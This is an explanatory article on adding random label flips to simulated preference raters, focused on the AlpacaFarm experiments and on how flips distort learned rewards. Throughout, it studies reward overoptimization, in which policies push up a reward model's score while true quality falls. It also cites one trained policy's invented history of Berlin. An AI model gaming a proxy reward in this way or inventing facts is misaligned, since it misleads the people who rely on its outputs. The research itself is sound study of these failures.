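# Injecting label noise into simulated preference annotators to mimic human raters

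## Simulated raters, flipped labels and reward overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF mostly with shaping style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, researchers who study RLHF often replace human raters with a simulated annotator, a program (usually a prompted language model) that picks the better response.

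Simulated raters tend to be more consistent than a crowd of people, so some researchers reverse a fixed share of their labels at random to make the data look as inconsistent as human data. The best-known case is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reversed a quarter of the labels. Training on them in simulation then showed reward overoptimization, a failure that also appeared with human labels but not with unflipped simulated ones. It is less clear whether random reversals reproduce human disagreement or only its average amount, and the difference could matter for training.

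### From one label to a trained model

One of the test questions in AlpacaFarm asks for the five most common causes of stress. Suppose a model produces two responses. Response A names five causes in one sentence, while response B gives a numbered list with a line or two of explanation for each. If a rater chooses B, the label is a single bit that records this choice, but not how close it was or why the rater made it.

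A reward model turns many such bits into scores. It is a model trained on preference labels to give each response a score, r, and in practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels:

P(rater prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(B) − r(A)]))

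Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, two points 88 percent and three points 95 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled this approach up to deep neural networks, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

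Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model already scores B two points above A, the loss is 0.13 for a label favoring B and 2.13 for a label favoring A. The gradient on the score gap is also about seven times as large for the label that contradicts the model. A wrong label on a pair the model had ranked correctly is therefore quite harmful, though a large dataset will usually contain other labels that push the scores the other way.

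The last step uses the scores to improve the policy, which is the model that generates responses. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

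### Reward overoptimization

The reward model approximates the raters' preferences imperfectly, so strong enough optimization for high scores starts to produce responses that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization keeps raising a policy's reward-model score but lowers its quality by the true standard, which had been rising until then.

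Drawing that second line takes a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a gold reward model, meaning a model that the experimenter treats as the true standard, both to label data and to judge results. Theirs had 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its labels, optimized policies against the small models, and checked the outcome with the large one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed

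R = d(a − b·d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the improved policy has moved from the original. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain also rose and then fell, but the curve had a different form.

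Gao and colleagues used no label noise in these experiments. The response with the higher gold score always won the comparison, but the curves still fell. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A reward model that has learned too little from clean labels can therefore produce the rise and fall, so the curve alone is not evidence of noisy labels.

Nor does random error in the scores explain the decline by itself. Gao and colleagues worked through a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, with a normally distributed reward and noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range. Picking high scores then means picking partly for lucky noise. If reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of true reward. That is a poor return, but true reward never goes down. A falling curve needs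 noise of some other shape, or errors that depend on the response. (Flipped labels are also one step removed from noisy scores, since training combines many labels before any score comes out.)

### Why simulate raters, and why they are too consistent

Researchers simulate raters mainly to save money and time. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models said in its announcement of AlpacaFarm that a simulated run of the whole process takes 24 hours and costs $200, while collecting feedback from crowdworkers can take up to weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Simulation can also supply a known right answer. In some experiments with simulated robotics and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they could measure exactly how much a policy had gained.

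A script like that is perfectly consistent, and a language model can come close. Language models pick each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always outputs the most probable word, so the same prompt should give the same verdict. People in a group have different standards, and each person is also inconsistent. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) notes that human evaluators have individual preferences, while one model makes all of its own evaluations. It reports an irreducible error, the scatter that remains after fitting a preference function, of 0.321 for GPT-4o and 1.251 for human evaluators. Llama 3.1 70B had an error of 1.139, close to the human figure, so the gap depends a good deal on which model does the rating.

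### Uniform flips and the disagreement they leave out

Uniform flips reverse each preference label with the same probability ε, called the flip rate, independently of the item, the rater and the other labels. For example, suppose judges in a baking contest compare pies two at a time, and a clerk tosses two coins before recording each winner. If both coins land heads, the clerk writes the loser's name instead. The flip rate is 25 percent, whether the judges compared a perfect pie with a burnt one or two pies that nobody can tell apart.

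Replacing a label with a random answer flips it only half the time, because half of all random answers are right by luck. Dubois and colleagues got their 25 percent flip rate by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses. Christiano and colleagues assumed, when fitting their reward model, that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent. They did so because people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference between the options. Uniform flips can represent these accidental errors, but they don't reproduce the patterns in how people disagree.

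**Item-dependent noise** is disagreement whose probability varies with the pair. The Bradley–Terry formula implies this kind of noise if it is read as a model of how labels arise, because it makes reversals common when the score gap is small and rare when it is large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew labels this way from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless version. This average is higher than AlpacaFarm's flip rate, but under the same formula a pair with a gap of three points has only about a 5 percent chance of reversal.

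**Rater-specific effects** are stable differences among raters in taste, care or interpretation of the instructions. For example, a judge who dislikes cinnamon may vote against it every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. These raters would disagree even if each were perfectly consistent.

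**Shared error** is a mistake or bias that many raters make in the same direction. Adding more raters doesn't correct it and only makes the wrong label look more reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, such as longer answers looking more helpful and fluent wrong answers winning. If every rater chose response B in the stress example only for its length, they would agree completely, but the label would not measure quality. Uniform flips cannot imitate this because they are equally likely for every kind of response.

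Between-rater variability is disagreement among different people on the same item, while within-rater variability is one person's inconsistency when shown the same item again. Within-rater variability can be large. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A dataset with one label per pair mixes both kinds of variability, so the two can't be separated.

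Uniform random label flips make within-rater and between-rater variability equal. If each label from a deterministic annotator is independently flipped with probability ε, its answers to the same question asked twice differ 2ε(1 − ε) of the time, or 37.5 percent when ε is 25 percent. Two copies of the annotator, each asked once, disagree at the same rate. People with stable tastes should disagree with one another more often than with themselves. Dubois and colleagues treated the two kinds of variability separately, using flips for within-rater variability and a pool of 13 differently prompted annotators for between-rater variability.

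### Three senses of "mimic"

A simulation might match the average amount of human disagreement, its structure, or its effect on training, but matching one does not imply matching another.

The amount of label noise is usually measured by the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a majority vote, choose the same response. Two crowds can have the same agreement rate but make different errors. In one hypothetical crowd, every label has a 25 percent chance of being flipped, so two raters agree on any pair 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In another, three quarters of the pairs are toss-ups, on which raters agree half the time, and everyone agrees on the rest, so the overall agreement rate is also 62.5 percent. But the first crowd gives the wrong answer on a quarter of the clear pairs and the second never does, so reward models trained on their labels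 are taught different things.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *AltRA-Test*. They built a statistical test of whether a language model can take one human's place on a panel of raters without lowering agreement by more than a small margin. In one simulation, the raters formed a larger and a smaller group, each with its own right answers. A model that followed only the larger group still passed at high rates. For studies in which disagreement itself matters, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter variant that also fails a model for making the panel too consistent. A simulated annotator without flipped labels could well fail that variant. Flipping some labels might bring its agreement back into the permitted range, but the annotator still wouldn't represent anyone's point of view in particular.

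Matching the effect on training is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to know when to stop optimizing, and it made AlpacaFarm's label flips attractive. But it is weak evidence of matching the other two, since Gao and colleagues got a rise and fall from labels with no noise. Conversely, a simulator that copied human disagreement exactly could still give the wrong stopping point if the size of the reward model or the number of comparisons differed from the real training run, because both also affected the height of the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

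## The AlpacaFarm experiments with flipped labels

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could develop a training method on cheap simulated labels and then apply it to human ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This model then wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions. Both crowdworkers and simulated annotators compared the responses in each pair. The team could then run the same training method on both sets of labels and see whether the outcomes matched.

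### The simulated annotators

The pool contains 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Prompts for the same model differ in format, number of worked examples and number of pairs presented at once. One GPT-4 prompt also asks the model to prefer long responses, and another asks it to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1, so the same prompt can produce different answers about the same pair. The prompts date from different stages of the project, and the team seems to have pooled the ones it already had without first working out how people differ.

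ChatGPT often replied that neither response was better, even when the prompt required a choice, so the team lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both". Such refusals are probably more common on close pairs, so they might have served as a crude signal of where people would disagree, which the flips don't provide.

AlpacaFarm produces the 25 percent flip rate in its training labels by deciding half of them with coin tosses. Those labels need no call to a language model, so the price of 1,000 labels drops from $12 to $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

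The pool of simulated annotators judges finished policies without random label flips. Dubois and colleagues reason that uniform noise doesn't change the ranking of models. This is right on average, since flips would shrink a win rate of 70 percent to 60 and one of 60 percent to 55 but leave the order the same. Judging without flips also means that the training labels reflect the same preferences as the judge's labels and differ only by the flips.

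As a baseline, the team used one of the GPT-4 prompts alone, at temperature zero and with no flips.

### The crowdworkers

On the human side, 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a qualification test of 25 comparisons. The five student authors had labeled a shared set of pairs beforehand and chosen test questions on which most of them agreed. They kept the 16 workers who matched their answers more than 70 percent of the time. During the main job they noticed that one worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others did, and they removed that person and the person's labels. (Their discussion of limitations puts the number of crowdworkers at 13, without explaining the difference.)

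This screening is a reasonable way to get good labels, but it changes what the human benchmark measures. A person who guesses on every question has about a 2 percent chance of getting 18 or more out of 25, so the test removes nearly all guessers. The worker who agreed with GPT-4 half the time may also have been guessing, since random answers would agree equally often. Guessing is the only kind of human error that uniform flips describe exactly, yet the team removed its clearest source from the human data and then added it to the simulated data. The remaining disagreement among the 16 workers should come more from close calls, different tastes and occasional lapses.

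The test also selected for people who think like five students in one research group. Unscreened annotators would probably disagree more, and annotators screened with a test written by other people might disagree about different things.

Removing a worker for disagreeing with GPT-4 is harder to defend, because GPT-4 also powers part of the simulator under test. The effect on the averages must have been small. If 15 workers agreed with GPT-4 66 percent of the time, adding back a sixteenth at 50 percent would lower the average by one point. But low agreement with GPT-4 could reflect either carelessness or unusual tastes, and this worker had already passed the authors' test. Comparing the worker's labels with other people's would have been a better check.

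The rating form offered four options, including "slightly better" for either response, and the guidelines asked workers to use the slight options as rarely as possible. About 18 percent of the labels were still slight preferences. The team treated them as ordinary preferences in training but released the labels with the distinction preserved. The human data therefore recorded which pairs were close, though only in the judgment of one rater per pair, and a simulator could have used this information to concentrate flips on those pairs.

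### Three sets of optimization curves

Without label flipping, the GPT-4 prompt matched the crowdworkers' majority vote 65 percent of the time, about as often as a crowdworker whose own vote was excluded from the majority (66 percent). The justification for adding noise therefore had to come from its effect on training.

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized policies against it in three ways: best-of-n sampling; expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses; and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge prefers the policy's response to one from Davinci003.

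With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell as the reward-model score went up. They also rose and then fell when the training labels from the pool were flipped and the unflipped pool was the judge. With the single GPT-4 prompt as both annotator and judge, win rates kept rising. A researcher who had only the GPT-4 version would conclude that these methods can safely run for much longer than they can. The researcher could also easily pick the wrong method, because best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO in that version, while PPO did better with human labels.

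The human and noisy-simulator curves match in a little more than their general shape. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps in both, out of a full run of 390. However, AlpacaFarm tuned the two runs separately. The coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the two reward models used different score scales. The step counts are therefore not quite comparable, and copying the simulated settings directly to human data would have given a poor value for the coefficient.

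The human curve is also less precise than a smooth rise and fall suggests. Each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a drop of two or three points between two measurements could be chance. The tables for human labels also list nearly the same win rate for best-of-1,024 (50.7 percent, in the main results) and best-of-16 (51 percent, in a later table). If both are right, best-of-n lost almost nothing between n = 16 and n = 1,024, which doesn't fit overoptimization. A naming error is more likely, because the team's list of response lengths for policies trained on human labels stops at best-of-128.

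### Flips or a varied pool

The noisy simulator differs from the GPT-4 baseline in that it uses a pool of annotators and flips 25 percent of the labels. To separate the effects of these two changes, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four kinds of labels: GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with 25 percent flips, the pool alone, and the pool with 25 percent flips. They then ran best-of-n with n from 1 to 1,024.

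Win rates in both versions without flips kept improving up to 1,024. They declined only with flips. The decline was strongest when the team combined flips with the pool, but it also seemed to be present when they added flips to GPT-4 alone. A varied pool without flips, with every annotator sampling at temperature 1, did not produce a decline.

This is the best evidence in the study that the flips matter, but it has limits. GPT-4 judged the GPT-4 versions and the pool judged the pool versions, so the safest comparison is between flipped and unflipped labels from the same annotator. All the judges were simulated. The experiment covers one 7B base model and one optimization method, the only one of the three that doesn't train the policy. It also stops at n = 1,024. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even with perfectly clean labels, so the unflipped curves might also turn down at larger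 n.

The team took the result to suggest that modeling within-rater variability may be important for understanding how models learn from human preferences. But with only one label per pair, the experiment doesn't really support distinguishing between kinds of rater variability. The flips introduce more disagreement than the pool's moderate amount, and they do so regardless of the pair, whereas disagreement within the pool depends on the pair. The ablation therefore changes the amount of noise and its placement at the same time.

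The pool may also be a weak test of variety. When Dubois and colleagues computed how often each annotator agreed with every other, the annotators clustered by underlying model (GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003). Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model, so the 13 prompts are closer to three slightly inconsistent raters than to 13 people. The ablation shows that this pool's variety did not cause a decline by n = 1,024, but a crowd with deeper disagreements might behave differently.

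### How the team chose 25 percent

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent, again with best-of-n and a simulated judge. Overoptimization increased more or less steadily with the flip rate, and they chose 25 percent because it was the lowest rate at which overoptimization appeared. In conference slides from October 2023, they wrote, "To capture the overfitting behavior, we simulate the variance in human feedback".

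The match between the human and simulated curves partly reflects how the flip rate was chosen. If 17.5 percent had been enough to make the win rate fall, the simulator would presumably use 17.5 percent today, and its curve would resemble the human one about as well. The simulated rise and fall is therefore not independent evidence that human labels contain errors equivalent to 25 percent flips. The sweep does show that flipping labels can produce this pattern in this setting, and that the effect grows with the flip rate.

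A stricter test would fix the flip rate in advance, so that the results could contradict the prediction of a decline. The team could have shown some crowdworkers the same pairs twice, measured how often they changed their choice, and set the flip rate to match before looking for a decline.

Such a measurement would also have fitted the stated purpose of the flips, which was to imitate within-rater variability. According to the README of *alpaca_eval*, an evaluation tool that the same team released later, the team measured variability by taking four labels of one pair and checking how often one of them differs from the majority of the other three. The four labels come from repeated sampling for a simulated annotator, but from four different people for the human figure. The human figure that the team used for comparison therefore includes differences of taste between raters, although the simulated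 noise was supposed to represent one rater's inconsistency.

The 25 percent threshold is probably specific to this experiment too. The grid is coarse, so the lowest rate that works could be anywhere above 17.5 percent. It could also depend on the number of labels (10,000 here), the size of the reward model and the largest n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons meant less overoptimization, so a simulator with 100,000 labels might need a higher flip rate to show the same decline.

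### Whether the simulator ranks methods correctly

Dubois and colleagues ranked systems by win rate in simulation and again with human labels and human judges. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean the same order throughout). This is the strongest result in favor of AlpacaFarm as a whole, and it doesn't depend on the shape of these curves.

That correlation includes systems the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. For these systems, the comparison only tests whether the simulated judges agree with the human ones, so nothing about the training labels, including the flips, could affect it. Without them, the correlation across the remaining six models is 0.94. Two of those six learned only from example answers, not preference labels.

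That leaves four methods whose results could depend on the simulated labels. With those labels, PPO ranked first, followed by best-of-n, expert iteration, and a simple method that fine-tunes the model on the preferred response in each pair. The order was the same with human labels. This is encouraging, though four methods would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. The team also left two other methods out of the human evaluation because they had done badly during development. The comparison therefore had little chance of finding a method that fails in simulation but works with people, which would be the most serious kind of simulation error.

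It is hard to say how much the flips contributed to the correct ranking. The single GPT-4 prompt, which had no flips, wrongly ranked best-of-1,024 above PPO. But it also lacked the pool, so isolating the effect of the flips would require a corresponding ranking of methods trained on the unflipped pool.

### What people thought of the trained policies

Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge policies trained on simulated labels. Before any preference training, the model won 44 percent of comparisons with Davinci003. PPO on human labels raised this to 55 percent, and PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50 percent. After PPO on the flipped labels from the pool, the model won 43 percent, about the same as before preference training.

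In the longer version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, because a simulator that reproduces more of the overoptimization trains a worse model. They recommend the noisy pool for developing and comparing methods, and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. In the announcement, they add a caution about the second use, calling direct transfer from simulated labels to human approval "brittle". Even the GPT-4 labels fell five points short of human ones.

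The advice seems sensible, but the flips can't account for the entire seven-point gap between 43 and 50 percent. Eight of the 13 annotators in the pool run on ChatGPT or Davinci003, and the pool samples at a higher temperature than the GPT-4 baseline. Human judges never evaluated outputs from a PPO policy trained on the pool without flips, or on GPT-4 with flips, so it's impossible to tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

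"Faithful" is also a strange word for the flipped pool, the simulator that did worst. Human labels are as faithful to human raters as labels can be, and they produced the best policy. If the flipped pool closely copied the crowdworkers, a policy trained on its labels should also have won about 55 percent of the time, but the actual policy fell 12 points short. The experiment found a trade-off between reproducing one symptom of training on human labels and producing a good model. It gives no reason to think that labels closer to human ones in other ways would also train worse models.

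The noise may not be the main reason for the shortfall. In simulation, with the unflipped pool as judge, PPO on flipped labels raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. That ten-point gain is close to the 11 points that PPO gained with human labels and human judges. If both tables describe the same policy, the reward model learned enough from the flipped labels to raise the policy's win rate with the pool, but crowdworkers saw no improvement. Much of the problem would then lie in what the pool prefers or fails to detect, which removing the flips would not fix.

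One published example suggests how the annotator pool could have missed factual errors. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on simulated labels wrote a long history in which "the Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". An annotator that doesn't check facts could easily prefer this to a short, vague answer. This is only one example, and the team found that policies trained on human labels also kept inventing facts.

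### Shared tastes for length and lists

The pool shared some of the crowdworkers' biases. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer response 62 percent of the time and the simulated annotators 64 percent. When only one response contained a list, people preferred it 69 percent of the time and the simulated annotators 63 percent.

Simulated and human raters can make the same errors if they favor length and lists over accuracy, and these preferences account for much of what the two have in common. According to the *alpaca_eval* README, a rule that always picks the longer response matches the majority of crowdworkers 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for a single crowdworker.

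The similarity comes from the language models, and the flips only weaken their existing preferences. At a 25 percent flip rate, a 64 percent preference for longer responses falls to 57 percent, and a 63 percent preference for lists falls to 56.5 percent. If the published figures describe the pool before flipping, as seems likely, the flips moved the training labels further from the crowdworkers' preferences on both length and lists.

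Policies trained on either kind of label wrote longer responses than the starting model, which averaged 278 characters. The lengths that Dubois and colleagues report make it possible to compare the two in more detail:

| Policy | Human labels (characters) | Flipped pool labels (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | not reported | 638 |
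| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | not reported |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | not reported |

Response lengths with human and simulated labels are almost the same for best-of-n but diverge for PPO. With human labels, responses became shorter between step 40 and step 200, as the policy went past its best point. In simulation, they became much longer between step 20 and step 80. The separately tuned penalties may explain some of this difference, and there are few measurements. Both win rates rose and then fell, but the two PPO policies may have gone wrong in different ways.

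### Later work on the same data

No published study seems to have used current language models to repeat the central comparison between human labels, flipped pool labels and unflipped labels from one model. A repetition under another name would be easy to miss, however. The original annotators and the 7B base model are several generations old, so it is an open question whether a newer model would need flips, or how many.

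*PORT* (2026), which proposes a way to train on preference labels that contain mistakes, still uses the AlpacaFarm data. It flips 30 percent of the labels and trains two newer models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B. On LLaMA2-7B, the new method's win rate, measured with a gold reward model, is 4.4 points above that of the strongest competitor that weights whole responses instead of individual tokens. The flips serve as a stress test for the method, regardless of whether they resemble human mistakes.

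An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold reward model built on Llama3-8B to relabel 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons, then trained a much smaller reward model, TinyLlama, on the new labels. PPO overoptimized against the smaller model, and earlier than it did on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset. The paper attributes the earlier onset to AlpacaFarm's smaller size, which made the reward model less accurate. If that is right, the flip rate at which a decline first appears should depend on the number of labels, but the 2023 sweep tried only one dataset size.

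## What uniform flips do to a learned reward

### The favorite stays the favorite

Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B with probability P. After flips at rate ε, A wins the recorded label if the rater chose A and the label survived, or if the rater chose B and a flip reversed it. The probability of a recorded win is therefore

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), so every preference moves toward an even split by the same proportion. At a 25 percent flip rate, the lead over 50 percent halves, so 95 percent becomes 72.5 and 60 percent becomes 55. The better response remains the favorite if the flip rate is below one half.

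Classification researchers have long studied uniform flips as symmetric label noise. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that, with two classes, this noise preserves the order of the true class probabilities as long as the flip rate is below one half. A flexible enough classifier with unlimited data therefore makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels.

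Uniform flips preserve the direction of a preference better than its size. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap equals the log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], which have no upper limit. After flips, P′ can't exceed 1 − ε, so the log-odds can't exceed ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. At a flip rate of 25 percent, that limit is ln 3, or about 1.10. Flips at this rate reduce the log-odds of a 95:5 preference from 2.94 to 0.97, and those of a 99:1 preference from 4.60 to 1.07. A reward model would need a great many labels to distinguish the two.

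If one GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero always gives the same verdict on a pair, P is 0 or 1 for every pair, and flipping 25 percent of the labels turns every preference into a 75:25 split. Collecting more labels for each pair would not help distinguish close calls from obvious ones.

### Scores that no longer add up

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what kind of rater the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Each response has a fixed true value, a rater perceives that value plus a personal error, and the rater picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, independently for every pair, the formula follows. Such a rater's mistakes become rare as the gap grows, whereas uniform flips set a floor under the error rate. (Gaussian errors, which give an older model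 due to Thurstone, don't have such a floor either.)

Because of the floor, flipped labels generally don't fit any Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose response A has a true reward 2 points above B, and B is 2 points above C. At a 25 percent flip rate, the observed log-odds are 0.80 for each neighboring pair and 1.05 for A against C. Bradley–Terry gaps have to add up, so the log-odds for A against C would need to be 1.60. Even with unlimited data, training on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives a gap of 0.63 between neighbors and 1.26 between A and C. The learned reward therefore understates the preference between neighbors (65 percent instead of the observed 69) and overstates the one between A and C (78 percent instead of 74).

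The compromise keeps the three responses in order, but sparser comparisons can lead to a wrong order. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and the dataset compares only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. The observed log-odds are 1.05, 0.66 and 0.66. A reward model can fit these three numbers exactly by placing W 1.05 points above Z and X 1.32 points above Z. It then wrongly ranks X above W, even with unlimited labels and the right favorite in each comparison. Clean labels on the same three pairs would have given the right order, as would labels with flips if the dataset also compared W with X as often as the other pairs.

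This matters because real preference data are sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each response only once, so a reward model has to connect responses through features they share, such as length or tone. It is hard to say whether flips reverse many rankings in practice, because that depends on which features the pairs share. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts Long and Servedio's more extreme 2008 result that, with simple linear scorers and standard convex losses, symmetric noise can leave a classifier no better than random guessing. Neural reward models are far more flexible, so it would be premature to expect the same of them, but the guarantee about ordering does depend on flexibility and plenty of data.

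The training loss shows where the compression comes from. Write L(g) for the loss when the recorded winner is ahead by a score gap g. A flip replaces L(g) with L(−g), so the average loss under flips is

(1 − ε)L(g) + εL(−g) = (1 − 2ε)L(g) + ε[L(g) + L(−g)]

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a split of this kind to explain which losses tolerate symmetric noise. If the sum in square brackets is constant, flips only rescale the loss and leave the best solution unchanged. The sum is constant for absolute error but not for the logarithmic loss used in reward modeling, where it rises from 1.39 at a score gap of zero to 4.04 at a gap of 4. Training on labels with 25 percent flips therefore amounts to training on clean labels at half weight, plus a penalty on large score gaps.

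Shrinking the scores makes little difference to best-of-n sampling, which uses only their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy is more sensitive, because its optimal policy depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient. Shrinking every score to a third therefore has the same effect as tripling the coefficient. This may be one reason AlpacaFarm needed a smaller coefficient with simulated labels than with human ones, although a tenfold difference probably has other causes too.

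Someone who knows the flip rate can undo the distortion. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this with a corrected loss. At a 25 percent flip rate, it is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. The paper developed the correction for a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, but it also works for reward models.

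Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead put the flip formula into the likelihood, with a flip rate that can vary by pair. This reduces the weight that training gives to surprising labels. At a 25 percent flip rate, a label that contradicts a two-point gap affects the training update a little over twice as much as one that agrees with it, rather than seven times as much.

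Dubois and colleagues trained their reward models with the ordinary loss, which doesn't correct for label noise. That is a fair choice for a simulation, since most people who train on human labels don't know the error rate and don't correct for it either.

### How much information the flips destroy

A corrected loss removes the systematic distortion but can't recover the lost information. A standard measure is Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large set of labels can pin down a quantity, in this case the score gap. For a yes-or-no label it equals the square of the slope (how fast the probability changes with the gap) divided by the variance of the label. For a clean label both slope and variance are P(1 − P), so the information is P(1 − P) as well. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and change the variance to P′(1 − P′). The share of information that survives is

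(1 − 2ε)² × P(1 − P) / [P′(1 − P′)]

At a 25 percent flip rate, this gives:

| Clean preference | Preference after flips | Clean labels that carry as much information as 10,000 flipped ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50:50 | 50:50 | 2,500 |
| 60:40 | 55:45 | about 2,400 |
| 80:20 | 65:35 | about 1,800 |
| 95:5 | 72.5:27.5 | about 600 |
| 99:1 | 74.5:25.5 | about 130 |

The loss is greatest on lopsided pairs because the rare votes for the weaker response carry most of the information about how lopsided the pair is. On a 95:5 pair, 5 percent of clean labels favor the weaker response. After the flips, 27.5 percent do, and 86 percent of those were originally votes for the stronger response.

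Chowdhury and colleagues' method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data, or four times as many when 25 percent of labels are flipped. This matches the calculation for near-even pairs. They get the factor by comparing two worst-case bounds, so it doesn't depend on the pair.

In either calculation, flips reduce the dataset's effective size by a constant factor, so a larger dataset can make up for them. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) finds the same for ranking. With a suitable loss, learning from noisy labels converges at the clean rate, scaled by a factor that depends on the noise. But AlpacaFarm's dataset was fixed at 10,000 labels, and the equivalent clean dataset would be quite small. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 clean comparisons.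 That threshold may not apply to a different base model, and AlpacaFarm's reward models clearly learned something. Still, a 25 percent flip rate could take a dataset of this size from comfortably large enough to barely large enough.

### What averaging can fix

Independent errors tend to cancel when several raters label the same pair. If each label has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 15.6 percent of the time and a vote of five 10.4 percent, and it takes nine raters to get below 5 percent. A reward model trained with one label per pair gets some of the same benefit by pooling similar pairs, since correct labels on other prompts tend to outweigh a flip that favors a rude answer on one.

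Taking a majority vote reduces the error from random flips, but not the error that raters share. Suppose every rater is fooled by a longer but worse answer on 10 percent of pairs, and 25 percent of all labels are then flipped at random. A single label is wrong 30 percent of the time, a majority of three 22.5 percent and a majority of five 18 percent. As more raters are added, the error rate approaches 10 percent. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to favor longer answers, and more labels would reinforce that preference.

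### Why noisy scores need not make quality fall

AlpacaFarm's flips came with a decline in win rate. Noisy labels do make a noisy reward model, but it is harder to defend the claim that best-of-n causes the decline by exploiting that noise. Gao and colleagues showed with their simple case that independent Gaussian error slows the gains from selection but never reverses them.

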